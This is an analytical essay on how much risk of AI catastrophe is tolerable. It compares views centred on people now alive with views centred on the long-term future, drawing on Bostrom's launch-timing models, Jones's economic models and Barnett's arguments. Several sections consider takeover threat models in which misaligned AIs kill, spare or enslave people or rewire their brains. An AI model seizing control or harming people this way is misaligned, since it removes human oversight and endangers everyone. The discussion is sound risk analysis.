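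Another commenter objected to this cosmic-stakes judgement, writing that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. A false claim that everyone will die could therefore frighten people into worrying more about AI than their own values warrant. Soares suspects that people who say they have these preferences would change their minds on reflection. The version of Schubert and colleagues' survey that described a very good future gives him some support, though the description did not sway everyone.

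### A takeover is not the same as a death toll

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, so he needs an estimate of deaths rather than takeovers. He says in note 21 that P(doom), the launch risk, can mean the expected fraction of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. A 50 per cent chance that everyone dies then counts as the same risk as the certain death of half of humanity.

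Note 22 supports the claim that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned system might not kill everyone. If a woman would accept up to a 30 per cent risk of death from launching superintelligence, and misaligned AI would kill half of all people on average, as Greenblatt guesses, she can accept up to a 60 per cent chance of misalignment. If she would accept a risk of death above 50 per cent, she can accept certain misalignment. Bostrom's simplest model puts the limit on the acceptable risk of death at 97 per cent.

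But this assumes that survivors of a takeover get the same long, healthy lives as people would after a successful launch. In Bostrom's model, the average person lives another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. If the AI were certain to be misaligned and to kill half of us, a launch would raise life expectancy only if the survivors lived more than another 80 years on average. If they lived only the usual 40, the average for everyone would fall to 20.

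An AI that cared enough about people to spare them might well give them better medicine too, since that would take few of its resources. Or it might preserve people as they are, much as conservationists protect a forest without curing the animals in it. So Bostrom's 100 per cent is possible under his assumptions, but it doesn't follow from the survival estimates alone.

Treating the two kinds of risk in note 21 as equal is also hard to accept. Most people would find it abhorrent to go ahead with a launch that was certain to kill a randomly chosen half of humanity so that the other half could live for centuries. A second launch might instead have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise give everyone the same long life. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the second launch worse, since it might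 leave nobody to have descendants. It seems strange to accept the second launch while refusing the first.

One answer is that choosing to kill people is morally different from taking a risk on everyone's behalf. Another is that the random killing leaves half of humanity with everything and half with nothing, which some people think is unfair even if everyone had the same chance. Both depend on something other than expected years of life. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and this comparison illustrates why.

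### The size of the loss on each view

Suppose that launching superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a takeover, and that the AIs kill everyone in half of takeovers and nobody in the other half. On the existing-people view, the risk of death is 15 per cent, or about 1.2 billion expected deaths. On the cosmic-stakes view, the expected loss is close to 30 per cent of the future, because humanity loses nearly all of it in every takeover.

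The AIs might let the survivors keep some of the supercluster. A trillionth of it would be ten stars, enough to make 8.2 billion people unimaginably rich. Someone with an existing-people view could prefer that outcome to the world today. Someone with a cosmic-stakes view would consider all but a trillionth of the future lost, and would still put the expected loss at 30 per cent.

A person can hold the existing-people view and still dislike being ruled by machines, because people alive now care about governing themselves and about what their grandchildren will be free to do. Christiano, commenting on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another 2023 post by Soares, called a takeover a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even without billions of deaths. But on the existing-people view, the loss of self-government has to be weighed against longer life and better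 health for the same people, some of whom would willingly give up political control in exchange.

The choice of view also affects which safety research to fund. Suppose a laboratory can afford one of two projects. One would reduce the chance of takeover from 30 to 25 per cent. The other would leave that chance unchanged but reduce the share of takeovers in which the AIs kill everyone from half to a quarter.

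Preventing takeovers would reduce the risk of death from 15 to 12.5 per cent and save 205 million people in expectation. Making the AIs more merciful would reduce that risk to 7.5 per cent and save 615 million, so it is three times as good on the existing-people view. On the cosmic-stakes view, making them more merciful is almost worthless, while preventing takeovers protects 5 per cent of the future.

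Greenblatt writes that on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of the population. This is right if one mainly wants to protect the long-term future, but the difference matters on the existing-people view. If the chance of takeover is 30 per cent, each person's risk of being killed in one is 7.5 per cent at the low end of that range and 27 per cent at the high end, a difference of 1.6 billion expected deaths.

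### AI successors with lives of their own

The cosmic-stakes verdict has so far depended on the assumption that a future run by AIs would be worth almost nothing. The researcher Matthew Barnett disputes this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). AIs that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave the universe without one. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of which species has it, therefore cannot assume that the AI takeover would be as bad as the asteroid.

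Barnett considers two reasons why a future with aligned AI might still be better. The first is that unaligned AIs might be less likely to be conscious. But he points out that consciousness has probably evolved several times, since humans and octopuses both seem to have it and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. Most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, and AIs could share that processing whether or not they are aligned. Developers would probably also train both kinds on similar human data.

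The second reason is that humans might use aligned AI to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett thinks this overestimates how utilitarian most people are. People are having fewer children, and they mostly create other conscious beings to use them, as when they breed animals for meat. He expects people who control AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AIs producing what they consume were conscious would then depend on efficiency, as it would in a world run by unaligned AIs.

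Barnett concludes that alignment could be good or bad from a total utilitarian perspective, and is plausibly about neutral. If so, a utilitarian has no clear reason to delay AI to stop it from replacing us. People alive now do have a reason to fear replacement, because they would all die. Barnett thinks these deaths are the main reason extinction caused by AI would be bad. On the existing-people view, he thinks aligning AI is clearly valuable, but he doubts that a long pause would be.

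Some people would still prefer a human future to an equally happy AI future. Barnett calls this "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist, meaning that it favours beings merely because of their species. Frick's idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake looks like one version of it. But someone who doesn't care about DNA can also prefer a human future, because our descendants would inherit much of our culture and many of our concerns. A person may reasonably want the future to contain friendship, humour or justice as we understand them. How far AIs would share these concerns depends on how much they absorb from human data, which Barnett expects to be quite a lot.

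The views also disagree about the AIs' own lives, whose value matters on the cosmic-stakes view but not on the person-affecting view.

| | The AIs have valuable lives | The AIs create nothing of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People live on in comfort | Existing-people view: little loss, or a gain. Cosmic-stakes view: little loss. | Existing-people view: little loss, or a gain. Cosmic-stakes view: nearly everything lost. |
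| Everyone dies | Existing-people view: everything lost. Cosmic-stakes view: little loss. | Both views: everything lost. |

Christiano had earlier given a reason to expect the outcome in the right-hand column. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says that people who welcome AI descendants are thinking of them as children, when they might be more like corporations. He imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising its own equivalent of profit. Barnett replies that an AI with strange goals could still have a good life. It might get real satisfaction from making paperclips, as a person can from owning a luxury watch.

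This reply works only if the AI feels something when it succeeds, or if satisfying a preference is good even when nobody feels anything. One of Barnett's commenters notes that people who expect disaster often picture AI as a pure optimiser without joy or curiosity. The commenter doubts that picture, but adds that conscious AIs would probably spend much more time working than consuming. If fear and stress made them better workers, their civilisation could contain a great deal of suffering.

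If there is a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would feel nothing, and their civilisation would otherwise be exactly as good as one run by humans, replacing humanity would lose 30 per cent of the future's expected value. To make up for this, civilisations of conscious AIs would have to be about 1.4 times as good as ours on average. Barnett could reply that a human-run future might also depend on machines that feel nothing, which would narrow the gap. But so much is at stake that even a small departure from "approximately neutral" to worse than neutral would matter. If replacement would lose even 1 per cent of the future's value, Bostrom's 2003 estimate implies that it would be worth delaying AI by millions of years to avoid a replacement that was otherwise certain.

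Another commenter argued that utilitarians should support alignment, and perhaps a slower pace, to preserve their options. People could still decide later to let AIs spread through the universe if AIs turn out to have valuable lives, but nobody could reverse a takeover by AIs that turn out to feel nothing. Barnett objects that this relies on humans having good enough values to choose well, which he doubts. His objection has some force, because people who controlled the universe might just use it for themselves. But the option is still valuable if there is a reasonable chance that they would learn more about consciousness and act on what they learned. Barnett has shown that replacement by AI is not automatically as bad as an empty universe, but not that a utilitarian should be indifferent to it.

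Many people would reject the whole comparison. They would count it against a moral theory if it could approve of killing 8.2 billion people because their replacements would be happier. Barnett does not endorse such killing either. He has utilitarian sympathies, but he also cares about people now alive and thinks everyone's death would be a tragedy.

### Outcomes worse than death

The comparisons above treat death as the worst outcome for a person, but an AI might keep people alive in permanent servitude or another condition they would find worse than dying. Greenblatt mentions that AIs might rewire everyone's brain to approve of them, which he counts as a kind of death. He also suggests that an AI might mistreat people to threaten someone who cares about them. He thinks AIs are unlikely to have a specific motive to harm people, and he gives no separate estimate for outcomes worse than death.

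Bostrom's simple model leaves out such outcomes because it assigns positive quality to life both before and after superintelligence. Suppose that a launch has a 10 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 good years through better medicine and a 90 per cent chance of killing them. Life expectancy is then 140 years, well above the 40 years without a launch. Now suppose that 8 of those 90 percentage points are instead a chance that the same medicine keeps everyone alive for 1,400 years in servitude, with each year as bad as a good year is good. This subtracts 112 good years from the expected total, leaving 28, so it would be better not to launch.

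If the AIs let people refuse treatment, servitude would last about 40 years and subtract only about three years from the total. A small chance of servitude therefore matters most if people could not escape it.

When the chance of a good outcome is higher, servitude has to be more likely or worse to change the decision. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of takeover, 70 per cent of launches give people 1,400 good years. Suppose a year of servitude cancelled out ten good years and people could not refuse treatment. Never launching would then be better if the chance of servitude were about 7 per cent, which is nearly half the chance of a takeover in which the AIs spare people.

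On the cosmic-stakes view, a takeover could be worse than losing the whole future. Suppose the chance of takeover is 30 per cent, and one takeover in thirty leads to suffering across many star systems, as bad as the future we hoped for would have been good. The expected loss then rises from 30 to 31 per cent of the future's value, or to 40 per cent if the suffering is ten times as bad. In the second case, ensuring that those AIs left the universe empty instead would cut the expected loss by ten percentage points, more than reducing the chance of takeover from 30 to 25 per cent would. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry between creating happy and miserable lives would care even more about preventing this suffering.

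This complicates the case for making AIs more merciful. A wholly indifferent AI might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to keep people alive and make them suffer. An AI whose training left it with a distorted interest in people might want to keep them alive for reasons unrelated to their welfare. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85 per cent expected something like this from most AIs with partly human goals, and imagined crude copies of people praising the AI around the clock. A project that gave AIs some concern for people without making sure it was the right kind could reduce the number of deaths and still make the outcome worse on both views.

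## How much risk to accept for cures and longer lives

Superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also cure what would otherwise kill them. How much risk a person should accept for such cures depends mainly on how long she would live without superintelligence and how long she could live with it.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's figures of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it come from his model of a simple choice between launching immediately and never launching. The 40 years are roughly global life expectancy at birth (73 years) minus the median age (a little over 30). For life after a successful launch, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate permanently, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

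If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average. More generally, launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is background mortality, the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. Someone whose yearly chance of death stays at *m* lives another 1/*m* years on average, so her remaining life is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ without superintelligence and *q*₁/*m*₁ with it. The formula gives the risk at which gambling on the longer life is worth as much as keeping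 the shorter one.

Bostrom also considers a modest case in which superintelligence fails to stop ageing and people gain only 20 years, living another 60 instead of 40. The tolerable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If life also becomes twice as good, it rises to 67 per cent. Under the same formula, people who see no value in living longer should accept up to a 50 per cent risk if life would become twice as good, and none if it would stay the same.

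In these figures, a year of life in the thirty-fourth century counts as much as next year. Bostrom's later models include people who value each year 3 per cent less than the one before. We can apply that discount to the simple choice by adding 3 percentage points to both death rates, which gives the last two rows of this table.

| Life after a successful launch | Equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
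| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years, no discount | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years, no discount | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 60 years, 3% discount | 15% | 58% | 92% |

The discount more than halves the highest acceptable risk, because the centuries that made up most of the gain now count for very little. Without a discount, launching would raise life expectancy even if it had a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. With the discount, a person would accept a 10 per cent risk but refuse anything above 44 per cent unless she also expected life to get better.

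The tolerable risk also falls if each extra year adds less value to an already long life. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even if winning also paid $10,000. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, 1,400 years would be worth about six times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. The tolerable risk would then be 83 per cent, or 18 per cent in the modest case.

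When a reader objected that the 1,400 figure looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is quite dangerous, because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks some critics are wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because nobody is safe to begin with. In roulette, even a one-in-six chance of death seems insane because a person who refuses to play goes home safe. But about 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes.

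He compares humanity instead to a patient with advanced heart disease considering bypass surgery. Without it, she might live several more months, with a small chance of dying each day that adds up over time. The operation could kill her immediately, but if it succeeds, she will have many more years in better health.

The analogy is persuasive largely because the patient has so little to lose. In Bostrom's main example, a successful launch multiplies remaining life by 35. For a patient with six months left, the equivalent operation would offer more than 17 years, and many patients would risk a lot for that. In the modest case, a successful operation would give the same patient nine months instead of six. Under the formula, she should accept up to a one-in-three chance of dying on the operating table for those three extra months, which is much harder to believe.

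Several readers objected that failed surgery kills one patient, while a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill her children and prevent any later generations. This objection is weaker on the existing-people view, because the model already counts the children as patients with their own lives to lose or extend, and later generations do not count. But a surgeon can operate on only the patients who agree, whereas launching superintelligence would also put people who had not agreed at risk.

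Bostrom treats a given chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of that share of people. Another reader applied this equivalence to the 97 per cent threshold. Bostrom's simple model then seems to approve of killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years, which the reader thought almost everyone would find morally reprehensible.

Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, under the stated assumptions. It leaves out how gains and losses are shared and the declining value of extra years, though his later models include some of these factors.

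This is a fair account of what the calculation proves. But the paper encourages the stronger reading, since its table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk" and its abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The reader also replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. A person can use the threshold to work out when a gamble would lengthen her own expected life, but not whether anyone may impose that gamble on others.

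### Risking extinction for wealth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper, not the version published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year while society uses it, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. When society stops using AI, people keep the higher standard of living permanently. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

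To compare wealth with survival, he values a year of life at about $250,000 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Using the AI for one year brings a benefit equal to 10 per cent of consumption, but it also carries a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 per cent. The benefit is larger, so the risk is worth taking. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 12 per cent, and society should never switch the AI on.

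Even at 1 per cent, society should eventually stop. As people get richer, they gain less from another rise in consumption and have more to lose by dying. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

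| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The first two rows differ enormously, and economists regularly use both values of γ. When γ is 2, there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. On the scale Jones uses, the average American's well-being today is 6 and the maximum possible is 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make life only one-sixth better, which is not worth much risk to a person who already lives comfortably.

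### Adding longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. Society makes a single choice, faces the whole extinction risk at once, and gets permanently faster growth if it survives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones then asks how the tolerable risk changes if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200. He includes an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

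| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk from about 5 to 29 per cent, while replacing rapid growth with infinite wealth raises it only to about 7 per cent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". An extra year of life can directly offset a chance of losing one, whereas extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty.

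Most of that 29 per cent remains even without economic growth. Jones discounts future well-being by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. Adding the death rate gives a total discount rate of 2 per cent without AI and 1.5 per cent with it. The tolerable risk from longer life alone is therefore 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 per cent.

Bostrom's death rates would give 69 per cent in the same calculation. Much of the two papers' apparent disagreement about how cautious to be therefore comes from how much they assume medicine would improve. Jones assumes the death rate is halved, while Bostrom assumes it is divided by 35.

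Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 1% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 1% of people. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which could lead them to accept less risk than his tables suggest. People in poor countries might accept more risk, because they have much more to gain from extra consumption. For most people in rich countries, greater wealth alone does not seem to justify more than a small risk of extinction, so the case for accepting a large risk has to rest on medicine.

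### Would superintelligence make people live longer?

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Nobody can test this yet, but the record of AI in medicine shows where the difficulties are.

AI has helped most with the early stages of drug discovery. The company Insilico Medicine used it to find a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and then to design a drug, rentosertib. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

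Other results have been disappointing. In May 2025, Recursion, another company that relies heavily on AI, stopped developing a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up had not confirmed early signs of benefit.

Human trials usually take years, and most drugs that enter them fail. A superintelligence might choose much better drugs and design faster trials. But proving that a treatment keeps people healthy for an extra fifty years would still be hard without waiting much of that time. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach people around the world. Some of those delays would probably remain after a superintelligence is launched.

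Delay matters more to people who discount the future. Suppose rejuvenation arrives 20 years after the launch, and people keep dying at the usual rate until then. Without a discount, the delay lowers the tolerable risk only from 97 to 95 per cent, because survivors still gain many centuries of life. With a 3 per cent discount, the tolerable risk falls from 44 to 21 per cent.

Curing diseases one at a time would also add fewer years of life than one might expect. Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in rich countries, because many of the people saved would soon die of something else. If superintelligence did no more than eliminate cancer, the tolerable risk would be about 7 per cent. To get close to 1,400 years, it would have to stop people from ageing.

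Forecasts vary widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, and suggested that human lifespans might reach 150. For someone of about the median age, a lifespan of 150 would mean nearly 120 more years and a tolerable risk of about 66 per cent, or 30 per cent with the discount. Amodei has a financial interest in optimism because his company sells AI, though he has also warned about AI's dangers.

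Demographers who extrapolate from past death rates expect far less. A 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered 23 rich countries and forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average. This is good evidence about ordinary medical progress and supports Bostrom's assumption that, without superintelligence, people alive today will die on roughly the usual schedule. It is little evidence of what superintelligence could do, because the method assumes no such break from past trends.

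Another reader asked why everyone should expect to receive the treatment. If only 10 per cent of survivors did, and the rest lived their normal 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the tolerable risk would be 77 per cent. If only 1 per cent did, the tolerable risk would be 25 per cent. But 99 per cent of people would then be accepting a one-in-four chance of death for no extra life, so an average can make a launch look reasonable when it would be very bad for nearly everyone.

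### Living longer without superintelligence

Recent developments make it seem more plausible that medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. In 2025, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened the lives of mice by about 30 per cent. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Life Biosciences to begin a human trial of partial reprogramming, a technique meant to make old cells behave like younger ones. The trial is for people with damaged optic nerves and mainly tests safety, so it will not show whether the treatment lengthens life.

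Many treatments that work in mice fail in people. But if this drug combination lengthened human lives by the same proportion as it does in mice, it would add about 20 years, as much as superintelligence does in Bostrom's modest case. Someone who could get those years from the drugs should not risk extinction to get them from superintelligence.

Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify waiting much longer before a launch. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away, and points out that progress so far has been slow. He also notes that specialised AI might help produce such a treatment without a full launch.

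A reader complained that Bostrom models several rates of safety progress in detail but never estimates the probability that ordinary medicine would greatly extend lives without superintelligence. The omission matters because that probability affects the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. A 10 per cent chance that ordinary medicine would give the average living person 1,400 years would raise life expectancy without superintelligence to 176 years and lower the tolerable risk from 97 to 87 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would lower the tolerable risk to 49 per cent.

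I would be surprised if the evidence from mice and early trials justified a figure near 50 per cent for people alive today. But even a small chance of very long life counts for a lot in this model, and it is inconsistent for Bostrom to rely on such chances after a launch but ignore them without one.

Other readers suggested cryonics, which preserves a person's body or brain at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive her. One observed that the argument for risking a launch works equally well for cryonics if the chance that preservation fails replaces the chance that AI kills everyone. A person who signs up risks only her own money and hopes, not other people's lives.

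Bostrom replied that there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone has signed up in the decades since cryonics became available, and he thinks the social obstacles are very large. People may not want to wake up in an unfamiliar world without their friends. Unless preservation becomes far more popular, it will barely raise the average life expectancy of people now alive. For the few who trust it, though, waiting does less harm, because dying before superintelligence arrives might not be final.

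### Why "now or never" hides the disagreement

If the only alternative is never to launch superintelligence, the cosmic-stakes view may tolerate as much risk as the existing-people view. Let *a* be the chance that humanity reaches a vast future without ever building superintelligence, and *b* the chance that it does so after a launch that avoids both extinction and AI takeover. The highest tolerable risk of extinction or takeover is then 1 − *a*/*b*.

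If *a* is 1 per cent and *b* is 50 per cent, the tolerable risk is 98 per cent, slightly above Bostrom's figure for existing people. The value of *a* could be this low. If settling other star systems by ordinary means took 5,000 years, and the background extinction risk stayed at one in a thousand per year, humanity would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long. Bostrom also argues that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, which would raise *b*. Under his 2014 definition, permanently giving up superintelligence could itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity could not reach most of that future without it.

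Someone more hopeful about ordinary progress might put *a* at 40 per cent. If *b* were still 50 per cent, the tolerable risk would be only 20 per cent. So the cosmic-stakes view can justify far less risk than the existing-people view, or slightly more, depending on what people could achieve without superintelligence.

Jones finds something similar when he gives more weight to future generations. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, reducing the discount lowers the tolerable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, the same reduction raises the tolerable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. The second result depends partly on his assumption that birth rates stay the same, which makes the population grow faster for ever when mortality falls. But in another of his examples, with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies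 a risk of up to 50 per cent. Future people would also benefit from longer lives, so a society that cares about them has to count that benefit as well as the chance that they never exist.

Governments and companies can also launch later. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while research is still reducing the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to include this option, and in August 2025 added corrected code, under which some pauses are worthwhile.

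An invented example shows how much difference waiting makes. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and 50 years of research would reduce that to 10 per cent. Background extinction risk is one in a thousand per year. Humanity has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the stars without superintelligence, and any successful launch gets it there. Existing people die at the usual rate until the launch, and those still alive then live another 1,400 years if it succeeds.

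| Choice | Average remaining life of people now alive | Chance of a vast future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never launch | 40 years | 1% |
| Launch now | 700 years | 50% |
| Launch in 50 years | 390 years | 86% |

In the first two rows, both views strongly favour launching now over never launching. They disagree once waiting is possible. The cosmic-stakes view then favours the later launch by a wide margin, while the existing-people view still favours launching now, because more than 70 per cent of people alive today would die during the 50-year wait.

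Better medicine could remove this conflict. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that treatments available within five years will slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. If death rates fell by the same amount, about as many existing people would die during a 50-year wait as would die in nine and a half years at current rates. Their average remaining life if they waited would rise from 390 to about 1,040 years. They could expect 700 years from launching immediately, so both views would favour waiting.

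## When to launch superintelligence

Developers could launch superintelligence at any time, not only today or in exactly 50 years, and research might make a later launch safer. Bostrom therefore uses a second model to find the launch date that would give people now alive the most remaining life on average.

### The risk at which waiting stops paying

The model uses the same yearly death rates as the choice between launching now and never launching, with *m*₀ at 1/40 (2.5 per cent) before the launch and *m*₁ at 1/1,400 after a successful one. It adds safety progress, the proportion by which research and testing reduce launch risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, the risk is 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two. If the risk falls continuously, it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *p*₀ is the starting risk and, for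 10 per cent yearly progress, *r* is −ln(1 − 0.1), or about 0.105.

If the launch comes in year *t*, average remaining life is:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best launch date depends on what one more year of waiting would do. If the risk is 50 per cent and a year of research removes 5 percentage points, the research adds 70 years of life per person on average (5 per cent of 1,400). But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them had a 50 per cent chance of 1,400 years. Their deaths reduce the average by 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, it is better to launch. A year of research then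 removes only one point, which adds 14 years, while deaths during the year subtract 31.5 years because the people who die had a 90 per cent chance of success.

The gains and losses balance when the risk reaches:

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

In the model, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch once the risk falls to about 19 per cent. That takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. If the risk starts below 19 per cent, it is best to launch at once.

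If the recommended wait is three years and people rerun the model a year later for whoever is then alive, the new recommended wait is two years, because the threshold stays the same while the risk falls. This answers one reader's worry that each rerun would give three years again and the launch would never come.

The table gives Bostrom's recommended waits, along with the threshold for each rate of progress.

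| Safety progress per year | Launch when risk falls to | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

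One entry differs from the published version, which gives 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress. A reader who re-ran the model found that it should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. At 1 per cent a year, research cuts that risk by only half a point in the first year, which is worth 7 years of life, much less than the 17.5 years lost to ordinary deaths. At 90 per cent a year, research removes nearly all the danger within two years, and further delay gains little. The longest waits come at rates in between. For someone who counts only years of life, the longest wait that any constant rate of progress can justify from the same starting risk is about 9.6 years, when progress is about 8 per cent a year.

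This result barely depends on the figure of 1,400 years. Even if survivors lived for ever, the threshold at 10 per cent progress would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk would still justify waiting nine years. Longer lives after the launch make a successful launch more valuable, which also makes it more worthwhile to improve the chance of success. One reader claimed that if survivors lived for a million or a billion years, the model would recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases, but this is true only if the alternative is never launching.

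Assuming a shorter life after superintelligence makes more difference. In the modest case, where superintelligence extends average remaining life from 40 to 60 years, the threshold falls to 6.4 per cent. The recommended wait is then about 11 years if the initial risk is 20 per cent and nearly 20 years if it is 50 per cent.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds the discount, the better life after the launch and the declining value of extra years, one at a time. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

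| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Now | 14.3 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the last | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | Now | 27.1 years |
| Extra years add less to a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

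The discount makes the largest difference when progress is slow. With a 50 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress, it changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years, although research is no faster and people die at the same rate. This is because the discount reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33. The ordinary year people live during each year of waiting, which was trivial without the discount, is then worth more than the small net loss from postponing the launch.

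Discounting can shorten the wait before launch, rather than lengthen it, if life afterwards is much better. With a 50 per cent risk, 10 per cent progress and no improvement in quality of life, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. An impatient person dislikes risking the life she has, which favours waiting, but she also dislikes putting off a better life, which favours launching sooner.

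A dangerous launch is worth postponing however good later life might be, because a person killed by the launch can enjoy none of it. With the 3 per cent discount and 10 per cent progress, even an infinitely good life would raise the risk threshold for launching only to about 34 per cent. A person facing a 50 per cent risk should therefore still wait about three and a half years.

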